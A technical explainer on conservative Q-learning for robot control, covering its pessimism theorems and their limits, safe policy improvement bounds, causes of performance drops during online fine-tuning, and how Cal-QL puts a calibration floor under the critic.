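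The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but in training a larger α pushes the policy towards the data. This shrinks D_CQL, which raises the α that the theorem requires.

Zhang and colleagues give a tighter bound for their milder version of CQL. Their correction equals D_CQL up to the cap, so it cancels the penalty for any policy whose D_CQL is at or below the cap, and no finite α meets their threshold for those policies. With a cap of 0.25 in the two-action example, these include every policy that picks the common action at least 60% of the time. The resulting critic is closer to the true value, but for these policies it has no margin to absorb sampling error.

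### When the policy keeps changing

Theorem 3.3 covers CQL(H), where the penalised actions follow the critic and the actor may prefer different ones. It leaves sampling error aside. Write π_Q for the distribution proportional to exp(Q̂), and let ε be the largest allowed distance between π_Q and the next policy. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The critic's value for the next policy is still a lower bound if

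$$D_{CQL}(\pi_Q,\beta)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\cdot\max_a\frac{\pi_Q(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

The left side is the pessimism CQL would add if the actor followed π_Q exactly. The right side is the most pessimism that a mismatch between the actor and π_Q could remove.

Suppose π_Q splits evenly between the two actions in the example. The left side of the inequality is 0.5625 and the largest ratio is 2.5, so ε can be at most 0.225. A policy that always picks the common action is at a distance of 0.5 from π_Q, which is outside the limit, and the critic does overestimate its value. With α = 0.2, the critic estimates the common action's value at 1.075, while the true value is 1.0.

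The actor's low learning rate doesn't by itself ensure this condition, which is about the distance between the actor and the policy implied by the critic's Q-values. If the critic changes faster than the actor, that distance can grow. Researchers could measure it during training, at least for a small set of actions.

### The assumptions together

- The main proofs treat the critic as a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, but then α must also outweigh the error from features that can't fit the values, and the bound holds only on average over the recorded states. For neural networks, they treat the network as linear in its parameters and assume one small gradient step per round, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks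 to future work.
- Every action appears in the data at every recorded state. The authors assume this for simplicity, but it excludes the fast slide from the peg example, and unseen actions like that one are the reason for having CQL. For an absent action, the formula divides by zero. In a table, its value would simply keep falling, which is pessimistic enough, but D_CQL becomes infinite for any policy that gives the action some probability. On an arm with continuous commands, almost every action is absent at any given state.
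- The bounds apply to recorded states only.
- Each state needs many visits, because the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number.
- α must be above its threshold, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends on the noise in the robot's movements and on the behaviour policy's exact probabilities. In the version with fixed features, it also depends on the true values, which are what the critic is supposed to estimate.
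- The actor must stay close to exp(Q̂).

### The check on a simulated robot

Kumar and colleagues also tested the lower bound directly. They trained critics on three datasets for the simulated hopping robot, averaged each critic's estimates of its policy's value over the recorded states, and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return. A negative difference means the critic underestimated the return. For comparison, they included BEAR and a common remedy for overestimation, taking the lowest value from a group of 20 ordinary critics.

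| Hopping dataset | CQL(H) | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Mediocre | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

CQL was the only method below zero on all three datasets, and the upward push brought its estimates closer to the truth, as Theorem 3.2 predicts. The pessimism held even though the critics were neural networks with an automatically adjusted α, a case the main proofs don't cover. This suggests that the theoretical conditions are stricter than necessary.

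This is still a small test that used one simulated robot and measured only averages. The average can be negative even if the critic greatly overestimates value in some states, and the bound in Theorem 3.2 is meant to hold in every state. On a real arm, the states where the critic overestimates value may be rare but may also be the ones where something breaks.

### From a pessimistic critic to a better policy

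Kumar and colleagues also prove a result about the policy itself. It uses a model of the world built from the recordings, in which each action leads to each next state exactly as often as it did in the data. They call this the empirical MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards). Let J(π, M) be a policy's expected return in the real world M, and J(π, M̂) its return in the empirical one. According to Theorem 3.5, the best policy under CQL's critic is the one that maximises

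$$J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{CQL}(s)\big]$$

with the average taken over the states that π visits in M̂. This follows because CQL's backup is an ordinary Bellman backup in M̂ with a changed reward, r − α(π/β − 1). The policy earns its usual reward and pays a fee for departing from the data.

Theorem 3.6 compares this policy, π*, with the behaviour policy in the real world. With high probability, J(π*, M) ≥ J(β, M) − ζ, where

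$$\zeta=2\Big(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{|A|}{n(s)}}\sqrt{D_{CQL}(s)+1}\Big]-\big(J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\beta,\hat M)\big)$$

|A| is the number of actions, and C_r and C_T reflect the noise in rewards and transitions. The large expression is the sampling-error term, and the part after the minus sign is the improvement term. The argument has three steps:

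1. In the empirical world, π* does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy pays no fee, and π* has the highest return after fees, so its return before fees must be higher by at least the size of its fee.
2. A policy's return in the empirical world can differ from its real return for two reasons. Estimated rewards may be slightly wrong, and wrong transition probabilities may lead the policy to different states. The latter effect builds up over time, which is where the (1 − γ)² comes from.
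3. The comparison needs this correction once for π* and once for the behaviour policy, so the sampling error counts twice.

The last step of the proof seems to contain a mistake. The proof shows that the behaviour policy's error is no larger than that of π* in any single state, and concludes that its average error over the states it visits is no larger either. But the two policies visit different states. If π* stays in states with plenty of data and the behaviour policy often visits states with little, the behaviour policy can have the larger average error. Writing the two errors as separate terms would repair the bound. The mistake makes no difference when all states have the same number of recorded visits, as in the calculation below.

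Theorem 3.6 doesn't require α to exceed the earlier threshold. A larger α helps here by keeping D_CQL small.

### Putting numbers into Theorem 3.6

Take γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and both constants at 1. The bracket is 100 + 9,900 = 10,000, and doubling it gives 20,000. With n visits to every state, the sampling-error term is

$$20{,}000\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,(D_{CQL}+1)}{n}}$$

The largest possible return is 100, so a bound that allows a loss of 100 guarantees nothing. For the sampling-error term to fall below 100, n must exceed 40,000 × |A| × (D_CQL + 1). Even if the policy stays very close to the data, that means 40,000 visits to each state for every available action. The peg example has five commands, so it would need 200,000 visits to each state, or about five and a half hours in each state at ten commands a second. Zhou and colleagues' recordings for the peg task contain about 17,000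 steps in total.

Reducing the term to a tenth of the largest return takes a hundred times more data. Setting the constants to 1 also understates the data needed, because the usual inequality for transition probabilities has a constant that grows with the number of states. For a world with ten states and four actions, at 95% confidence, that constant is about 5.3, which raises the requirement from 40,000 visits per action to more than a million.

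The improvement term can make ζ smaller or negative, and a negative ζ would guarantee an actual gain. Suppose the behaviour policy has a return of 40 in the empirical world and π* has a return of 70, so the improvement term is 30. To guarantee that π* does no worse than the behaviour policy, the sampling-error term must be at most 30, which takes about 440,000 visits per action. If the behaviour policy's true return is also 40, about 82,000 visits per action are enough to guarantee that π* has a return above zero. The improvement term can never exceed 100 here, so it has little effect on ζ with a few hundred visits per state, when the sampling-error term is well above 1,000.

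The bound is also loose in a way that more careful constants wouldn't fix. If π* equals the behaviour policy, the true loss is zero, but the formula still gives 20,000√(|A|/n) because it adds the two policies' errors even though they cancel.

For a robot with continuous states, the count n(s) rarely exceeds 1, because two camera images or two sets of joint readings are almost never identical. Even dividing the range of each of seven joints into only ten parts gives ten million cells, far more than the 17,000 recorded steps could fill. With n = 1, the bound allows a loss of at least 20,000 when the largest possible return is 100, and with continuous actions |A| is also infinite. Where CQL works in practice, it does so because the network generalises between similar states, and no term in Theorem 3.6 measures how well it does that.

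The theorem is also about expected return over many attempts, after offline training has finished. It doesn't bound the probability of failure. Bounding that probability requires a different kind of critic. Cal-QL has a separate bound on regret during fine-tuning.

### Safe policy improvement with a fallback

The idea of guaranteeing an improvement over an existing policy, called the baseline, is older than CQL. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) considers every world that is plausible given the data and picks the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every world, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain can't be negative. If the real world is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is safe, in the sense that it performs at least as well as the baseline. Finding that policy exactly is NP-hard,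 so no efficient general method is known.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simpler rule called SPIBB. Wherever the data has fewer than N records of an action in a state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action, and it optimises freely elsewhere. The guarantee is much like Theorem 3.6, with a sampling-error term that shrinks as √N grows and the same kind of improvement term, but N is a setting rather than a property of the dataset. CQL has no such fallback to the baseline when data is scarce.

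The required counts are still very high. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests was a grid of 25 squares with four moves and a discount of 0.95. At 95% confidence, their formula needs about 330,000 records of an action in a square before the sampling-error term drops to the largest possible return. They also say that the 2016 bound would have been trivial in all their experiments. Two earlier methods that they tested accept a new policy only if it passes a safety test, and no policy ever passed.

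The settings people use in practice are far below these counts. The experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) set N to 10, as the best compromise. With that setting, the guarantee for the 25-square grid would allow a loss of about 180 times the largest possible return. SPIBB nevertheless did well in tests, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that is allowed to reduce the probability of rarely recorded actions. It has no proof of safety, but they found it safer in practice than the version with the proof.

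The proof for the 2019 method, which replaces the strict minimum count with a gradual limit on how much the policy can change, turned out to be wrong. It assumes that, on average, the uncertainty at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) give a simple counterexample in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. An action leads to one of m end states with equal probability. Each end state gets about 1/m of the visits, so the uncertainty there is about √m times as large. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.01, but two end states already give a factor of about 1.41, which violates the assumption.

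Scholl and colleagues repaired the method and proved the new version safe, but they concluded that such guarantees become useful only with "huge amounts of data". Their best results came from another variant without a proof. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) continue the search for stronger guarantees. The pattern in this work is that policies perform far better than their bounds guarantee, and the bounds are of little help in choosing between them, though none of this refutes CQL's theorems.

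### Why pessimism helps, and what kind

If CQL's own guarantees are this weak on realistic data, there could still be a more general reason to prefer a pessimistic critic. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give one that has nothing to do with robots or even with learning over time. Someone chooses the option x̂ with the highest estimate f̂, when the true values are f and the best option is x*. The loss is then limited by

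$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\ \le\ f(x^*)-\max_x\hat f(x)+\max_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

This is a condensed form of their theorem. It holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and its true value is below that estimate by at most the largest overestimate.

In the peg table, the best true value was 0.60, the highest estimate was 0.80 and the largest overestimate was 0.60. The bound is therefore 0.60 − 0.80 + 0.60 = 0.40, which equals the robot's actual loss from choosing the fast slide. Subtracting 0.50 from the fast slide's estimate lowers the highest estimate to 0.58 and the largest overestimate to 0.10. The bound falls to 0.60 − 0.58 + 0.10 = 0.12, and the actual loss falls to zero.

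If one good option has a reasonable estimate, the loss stays small even when all the others are badly underestimated. But a single large overestimate can ruin the choice, and large overestimates are more likely when there are more options. Buckman and colleagues therefore argue that a method without pessimism needs data about every possible policy, while a pessimistic one needs data about at least one good policy.

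"The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization" distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. Uncertainty-aware methods subtract more from value estimates where the data leaves more uncertainty. Proximal methods, among which the paper includes CQL, subtract more the further the policy moves from the data. The proximal penalty doesn't go away as the dataset grows, so these methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

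In the two-action example with swapped rewards, a large enough α made the critic rank the worse action first. CQL's formula includes only each action's share of the data, so ten million recordings with the same shares would give the same wrong ranking. Kumar and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that a larger dataset allows a smaller α. They also describe a version of CQL that divides the penalty by the number of records, so the penalty vanishes with enough data, but the standard algorithm doesn't do this.

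Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work out what a penalty based on uncertainty can achieve. Their method subtracts a quantity Γ(s, a) from each estimated backup. With high probability, Γ must be at least as large as the backup's error, for all states and actions at once. The policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is then at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

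Here π* is the truly optimal policy, and the sum runs over the H steps of an attempt. The bound depends only on the uncertainty along the optimal policy's own path. For the peg task, the recordings would need to include a good way to insert the peg, but they could cover everything else poorly. If they don't include one, Γ is large along that path and the bound is useless.

The result also uses the best policy as its comparison, which is more demanding than the behaviour policy used in Theorem 3.6. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features and the data covers the best path well, the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded attempts, so halving the loss takes four times as many attempts. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on d and H.

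This theory supports pessimism in general more than it supports CQL. CQL's penalty isn't a valid Γ, because it doesn't track the size of the error. An action that makes up a fifth of the recordings gets the same penalty whether that means two recordings or two million. Doing better is hard because nobody knows the right features for a camera-guided arm, and in 2020 Buckman and colleagues saw no usable way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. They expected better measures to make methods like CQL obsolete. EDAC, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement between critics, now scores well above CQL, but ReBRAC comes close to EDAC by staying near the data, so the prediction has only partly come true.

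## Why performance drops when fine-tuning begins

CQL's theorems limit how high the critic's values can be, but not how low. If a policy's true value is 0.8, a critic's estimate of 0.1 is still a valid lower bound. Underestimating this much may do little harm during offline training, because the policy depends only on which action has the higher value. It starts to matter when the robot practises and collects rewards on their true scale.

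Nakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned CQL on eleven simulated tasks, training on a mixture of old and new data. CQL improved on nine tasks and got worse on two. The table shows eight of the eleven, with scores as percentages of the highest possible score. The last column is calculated from the regret they report.

| Task | Before | After | Average during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | 55 | 13 | 14 |
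| Kitchen, incomplete demonstrations only (kitchen-mixed) | 56 | 50 | 45 |
| Kitchen, some complete demonstrations (kitchen-partial) | 71 | 75 | 69 |
| Kitchen, all complete demonstrations | 13 | 34 | 30 |
| Hand opening a door | 22 | 88 | 64 |
| Hand moving a ball | 6 | 69 | 29 |
| Large maze | 25 | 87 | 65 |
| Pick-and-place from camera images | 50 | 97 | 85 |

The pen policy averaged 14, so its performance must have collapsed early and stayed low. On kitchen-mixed, the average is below both the starting and the final score, so performance dipped and then partly recovered. Performance can also dip partway through when the final score is higher than the starting score, as it did on kitchen-partial.

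Zhou and colleagues call these cases unlearning and forgetting. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the policy may later recover. Forgetting destroys what the policy learned in pre-training, and further training hardly restores it. The pen result looks like forgetting and the kitchen-mixed result more like unlearning. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone when performance drops.

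Recovery can be fairly quick. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 24 fine-tuning runs of a different method on simulated running and hopping robots. All of them regained their starting performance within 38,000 steps, with a median of 12,000. The peg robot receives ten commands a second, so 12,000 steps would be 20 minutes of worse performance.

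### Values on the wrong scale

Nakamoto and colleagues trace CQL's unlearning to values that are far too low. Suppose the pre-trained policy presses the peg in slowly. That action has a true value of 0.8, but the critic's estimate is 0.1. A sideways push has a true value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.05.

1. Before practice, the critic ranks the two actions correctly, so the policy presses slowly.
2. While exploring, the robot sometimes pushes sideways and gets an average return of 0.3. The critic's estimate for the push rises towards 0.3.
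3. When that estimate passes 0.1, the push looks better than pressing slowly. The policy switches, and its true value falls from 0.8 to 0.3.
4. The robot still presses slowly now and then, and each attempt pulls that estimate up towards 0.8. Once it passes the push's estimate, the policy switches back.

If every attempt closes a tenth of the gap between estimate and return, the push's estimate reaches 0.118 after three tries and takes the lead. Even if it has risen to 0.3 by the time the robot tries pressing slowly, four tries raise the estimate for pressing slowly to 0.341, enough to overtake it. If the estimate for pressing slowly had started at its correct value of 0.8, the push, which is worth only 0.3, would never have taken the lead. Cal-QL applies this principle by putting a floor under the critic's values.

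The example depends on which action's value is corrected first. The policy starts out mostly pressing slowly, so one would expect practice to correct the value of that action first. The push can only receive a higher value than the slow press if the corrections are uneven, either by chance or because the network adjusts some actions faster than others. An error that is the same for all actions does no harm, since it leaves their ranking unchanged. *OGPO* (2026), which fine-tunes generative robot policies, similarly treats a constant error in the critic as less important than errors in the relative values of actions.

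CQL can estimate a true value of 0.8 as about 0.1 even when its penalty at each step is small, because the penalty accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.014 per step adds up to nearly 0.7 over a long attempt.

The main diagnosis comes from the pick-and-place task, in which a simulated arm has to put an object in a bin and ignore a distractor. After 50,000 steps of offline training, CQL's average value on the recorded data was far below the true returns. When fine-tuning began, the values jumped and the success rate fell. Performance recovered while the values moved to their true range.

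That timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because more practice could have improved the values and the policy independently. A maze experiment gives stronger evidence. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values on this narrow dataset were much too low, and its performance dropped as practice corrected them, then never recovered. Cal-QL, which differs from CQL only in its floor, had no drop on the same data.

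On a more varied dataset for a maze of the same size, the values needed little correction and neither method's performance dropped. This would explain why CQL shows initial unlearning on the kitchen, hand and pick-and-place tasks but not on the standard mazes, whose datasets cover many routes. Many robot datasets are closer to the narrow case, especially those with a few dozen demonstrations of one task.

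### The downward spiral

In the runs above, the old recordings stayed in the training data, making up a quarter of each batch on the kitchen tasks and half on most others. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, CQL and IQL fell to almost 0% success on kitchen-partial and did not recover. Cal-QL also fell but recovered, though it had difficulty improving beyond its pre-trained level. Its values were already on roughly the right scale, so a scale mismatch can't fully explain its drop.

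Zhou and colleagues begin their explanation with the Bellman backup. Suppose the robot records a new step with reward 0 that leads to an unfamiliar state. The true value of the policy's next action there is 0.6, but the pessimistic critic estimates it at 0.1. The target for the new step is therefore 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, when it should be 0.588. If the critic had valued that step at 0.5, which is fairly accurate, training now pulls the estimate down towards 0.098. The step before it then gets a target of about 0.096, and so on back through earlier steps.

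They call this a "downward spiral". It is the reverse of the fast-slide example, where backups spread a value that was too high. Keeping the CQL penalty on during fine-tuning worsens the spiral, because the penalty keeps lowering the values of unseen actions while there are only a few new recordings to learn from. In their kitchen runs, the policy had already lost its pre-trained behaviour by the time the critic's values recovered.

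A lab could distinguish the two mechanisms by plotting the critic's average value. With a scale mismatch, the values jump up towards the true returns when practice begins, whereas in a downward spiral they first fall further.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Cal-QL on kitchen-partial with 0, 5, 10 or 25% offline data in each batch. The less offline data they kept, the more performance dropped. They measured the critic's Bellman error separately on the old and the new data:

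- On the new data, the error stayed small whatever the share of offline data.
- On the old data, the error grew as the share shrank, and the average value diverged.

CQL and IQL behaved similarly. So the critic was fitting the new data well while its fit to the old data got worse. Monitoring only the error on the current training data would not have revealed this problem.

A growing error on old data isn't always a problem, though. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the maze recordings cover nearly every location, while fine-tuning has a single goal, so a policy can forget most of the maze and still reach that goal. The error is more worrying when the old data contains behaviour that the robot still needs.

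Later work found the same pattern, though its strength varied. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compares a case where the Cal-QL policy was much worse than its training data with one where it was better. Without offline data, the critic's error on the old recordings rose above 1,000 in the first case, and its values diverged. In the second, the error peaked near 100 without divergence. This may be because a poor policy's own attempts contain little of the good behaviour in the recordings. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied the share of offline data between 15% and 50%, and smaller shares also gave deeper drops.

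The spiral explains IQL's collapse less well than CQL's, because IQL's backup never uses unseen actions. IQL can still misjudge unfamiliar states, and that might be enough to start a spiral, but CQL-style pessimism would not be the cause.

### Rare but very large errors

Both explanations so far begin with values that are too low. In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found mostly the opposite error in methods designed for fine-tuning. They compared the critic's values on newly collected data with the returns that followed. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on a simulated walking robot, Cal-QL's values were too high by 55 on average, with a standard deviation of about 109.

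The errors were also heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones were much more common than in a normal distribution. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Cal-QL's errors had a kurtosis of 8.54, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. ENOTO, a method that combines many critics, had an average error of only 6 but a kurtosis of 9.00. As with the fast slide, a critic can be nearly right on average and still be very wrong about the action the policy picks.

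Guo and colleagues give two causes for the drop. First, taking the maximum in the backup favours overestimates, as it does in offline training. Second, some of the new data differs more from the offline data than the rest does. On a hopping task, the error tended to grow with distance from the offline data, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 for two measures of distance (1 would be a perfect correlation).

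Squared-error training gives extreme values more influence over the critic. An error of 100 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 10, so a handful of records can dominate an update. To test the effect, Guo and colleagues took two copies of the same pre-trained agent and added normal noise to one critic's values and heavy-tailed Cauchy noise to the other's. The Cauchy noise led to larger value errors and lower returns. They describe the two kinds of noise as having the same mean and variance, but a Cauchy distribution has neither. They presumably matched samples or used a truncated version, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

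These errors probably explain slow or unstable improvement better than they explain the first drop. In Guo and colleagues' results, Cal-QL's score on the walking task barely changed over 100,000 steps, going from 83.3 to 83.7. They also found that purely offline algorithms usually still underestimate values during fine-tuning. CQL's critic can therefore start with values that are too low, while a method designed for fine-tuning can end up with values that are too high. *OGPO* describes values swinging widely in both directions during a single run.

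### Causes outside the critic

Performance can drop even when the critic has time to adjust before the policy changes, which suggests that bad values aren't the only cause. On six tasks, Zhou and colleagues froze the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained on new data, and performance still dipped once they unfroze it. They attribute this to the policy having to adapt to new states and to a critic that has changed in the meantime. A frozen policy also gives the critic little evidence about actions the policy doesn't take, so the values of those actions may still be wrong when the policy starts to change.

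Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested the critic's role more directly. They first confirmed on four tasks that removing the offline data often makes CQL collapse early. The exception was opening a door, where the policy had little success to lose. They then added a penalty for changes to the pre-trained critic:

$$\alpha_{KL}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Q_{\text{offline}}(s,\cdot))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(Q_{\text{online}}(s,\cdot))\big)\Big]$$

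The softmax turns the values of the actions in a state into preferences between them, and D_KL measures how much two sets of preferences differ. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the softmax unchanged, so estimates of 0.10 and 0.05 can rise to 0.80 and 0.75 without any penalty. The penalty discourages changes in how the actions compare, including the change that lets the sideways push replace the slow press as the preferred action. A stronger penalty slowed the critic's change, but performance still collapsed.

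This is evidence that the critic isn't the only cause, but slowing the critic's changes doesn't stop them, and Cho and colleagues don't rule out critic instability as a contributing cause. The result also differs from that of *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, where slower value updates made the drop smaller. Slowing the critic may have been more effective there because that paper's related experiments kept some offline data.

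Cho and colleagues had more success with holding the policy itself close to its pre-trained version early in fine-tuning. They support this with a bound. If d and d′ describe how often two policies visit each state and action, the critic's average error differs between them by at most

$$2Q_{\max}\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1$$

where Q_max is the largest possible value. In the peg task Q_max is 1. If a tenth of the visits move elsewhere, the distance is 0.2, and the average error can rise by up to 0.4. So a policy that changes quickly can make a critic unreliable even before the critic itself has changed. The policy then follows the unreliable values to still less familiar states.

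The policy can also lose its pre-trained behaviour through imitation. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) studied methods that keep part of the policy close to the data by imitating it. Once the offline data is gone, these methods can imitate only the robot's own recent attempts. Continued imitation quickly erased the pre-trained behaviour and narrowed the range of actions, which left the critic with less to learn from. This can't explain CQL's collapse, because CQL's actor has no imitation term. IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation, so the same process may have contributed to its failure on kitchen-partial.

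### Whether some drop is unavoidable

Even a critic without pessimism has to change during fine-tuning. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) trained policies to nearly 100% success and then trained critics for them with ordinary backups. These critics still gave their highest values to somewhat different actions than critics trained online did. A critic trained offline estimates the value of the original policy, but fine-tuning requires estimates for the improved policy.

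Performance doesn't have to fall while the critic changes. *SMAC* (2026) evaluates policies along the straight line between the network weights before and after fine-tuning. On tasks where performance dropped, the line passed through a region of low returns for every method except the paper's own. On one hopping dataset, three of four methods improved steadily along the line, and those three had no drop during training. Training doesn't have to follow a straight line, so a low-return region on the line doesn't prove that a method must cross it.

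Zhou and colleagues argue that no method that discards the offline data can avoid an initial drop on every task and dataset, because a tiny change in an action can make a huge difference to the return. Suppose a peg goes in only if the gripper is within one millimetre of the hole's centre. A policy that always lands 0.8 millimetres off succeeds every time, but it fails every time if an update moves it 0.3 millimetres farther from the centre. The policy has forgotten almost nothing, and a small correction restores its performance.

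Their own method often dips like this and then recovers quickly. On the states it visits, its policy stays close to the pre-trained one, while the policies of CQL and Cal-QL move much further away. This suggests that brief unlearning is sometimes unavoidable when a policy changes at all, while forgetting can be avoided, at least on the tasks they tested. Their argument is also about the worst case, and CQL showed no initial drop on the standard mazes when it kept the offline data.

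A robot can always go back to its old policy if the new one is worse, and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback for this reason. But the robot's operators would first have to notice the drop. A policy with a true success rate of 65% will usually succeed in 9 to 17 of 20 trials, so operators would notice a collapse to zero but could easily miss a fall of ten percentage points.

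## How calibrated Q-learning puts a floor under the critic

One cause of the drop at the start of fine-tuning is a critic whose values are far below the returns the robot gets. Cal-QL addresses this by using CQL's penalty but turning it off for any value that has fallen to what a reference policy earns from the same state. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference.

### Calibration and the one-line change

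A critic for a policy π is calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if, at every recorded state s,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\ \ge\ V^{\mu}(s)$$

The left side is the critic's average estimate for the policy's own actions in a given state, and the right side is the reference policy's true expected return from that state. From here on, μ is the reference policy, although in CQL's objective it stood for the actions whose values CQL pushes down. "Calibrated" has a different meaning in statistics, where events forecast at 70% should happen 70% of the time.

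CQL's theorems put a ceiling on the same average at the policy's true value, V^π(s). A critic that is both pessimistic and calibrated therefore lies between V^μ(s) and V^π(s), which is possible only in states where the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. If the policy earns 0.4 from some state and the reference earns 0.5, a calibrated critic has to overestimate the policy by at least 0.1. An offline-trained policy can be better than its data on average and still be worse in some states, so the floor and the ceiling will sometimes conflict.

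To get a calibrated critic, Nakamoto and colleagues change the first term of CQL's penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The Bellman error is unchanged. When Q(s, a) is above V^μ(s), the maximum is Q(s, a), and the penalty pushes it down as in CQL. When Q(s, a) is below V^μ(s), the maximum is V^μ(s), which is constant with respect to the critic's parameters, so its gradient is zero and the penalty stops pushing Q(s, a) down.

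The floor is soft because the new term doesn't raise low values back up to V^μ(s). The Bellman error can still keep a value below the floor, for example when the critic's estimate for the next state is too low. For a critic stored as a table, Nakamoto and colleagues argue that a large enough α keeps the values above the reference. For neural networks, they report only that the method was calibrated on average over the recorded states in their experiments.

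*RankQ* (2026) gives another reason to limit CQL's pessimism. After enough offline training, its Q-values can drop so steeply as actions move away from the recorded ones that the actor gets excessively large gradients.

### Training with recorded returns

The floor requires the behaviour policy's true value, which is unknown. Cal-QL estimates it with the return-to-go, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step to the end of its episode. In the peg task, this sum is positive throughout a successful attempt and 0 throughout a failed one. The calculation doesn't use a critic, so extrapolation errors can't affect it.

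The algorithm goes like this:

1. Work backwards through each recorded episode and store the return-to-go with every record.
2. Train the critic offline with the modified penalty, and train the actor as in SAC.
3. Let the robot practise. When an episode ends, compute and store its returns-to-go as well.
4. Draw a batch that is usually half old recordings and half new ones, and update the critic and the actor with the same objectives as before.
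5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

On the door-opening task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that a larger share of old data generally slowed improvement.

Because the loss uses a return for every record in the batch, the floor on new records comes from the robot's own recent attempts. This floor rises as the policy improves and falls if the policy gets worse. If it falls, only the old records, which make up half the batch, keep the original floor.

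Cal-QL applies the floor only to actions sampled from the policy. CQL also penalises the Q-values of uniformly random actions, and Cal-QL puts no floor under those. This fits the definition of calibration, which averages Q-values over the policy's actions.

The Python listing in the paper's appendix is risky to copy when reimplementing the method. It subtracts the log-density of the sampled action from Q before comparing the result with the return. If the policy concentrates on a few actions, this log-density is large, so the penalty would stop while Q was still above the floor. The listing also evaluates the target critic at the current state instead of the next one. It is probably a sketch rather than the code that produced the results.

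Cal-QL adds no settings of its own but keeps CQL's, including the penalty weight α. Nakamoto and colleagues used α = 1 on the simulated hand and α = 5 in the kitchen, and adjusted α automatically in the mazes. For pick-and-place, they tried several values and settled on 5 offline and 0.5 during fine-tuning, a tenfold reduction.

### What a floor of 0.5 prevents

In the earlier peg example, CQL's critic valued the slow press at 0.1 instead of 0.8, so a sideways push worth 0.3 could overtake it. If the behaviour policy earns 0.5 from this state, Cal-QL's penalty stops lowering the estimate for the slow press at 0.5, and the estimate stays near that value. It is still 0.3 too low, but the push's estimate only rises towards 0.3, so the policy keeps pressing slowly.

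The policy can still switch to a worse action. Suppose wiggling the peg has a true value of 0.6 and an initial estimate of 0.45. If each attempt again closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value, four attempts raise the estimate to 0.502. The policy then switches to wiggling, and the policy's true value falls from 0.8 to 0.6 until it has tried pressing slowly often enough to switch back.

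So even in the ideal case, the floor only keeps the robot from doing worse than the reference policy. It can still do worse than it did after offline training. A better reference policy limits the drop more. With a floor of 0.75, for example, only actions worth between 0.75 and 0.80 could replace the slow press by mistake.

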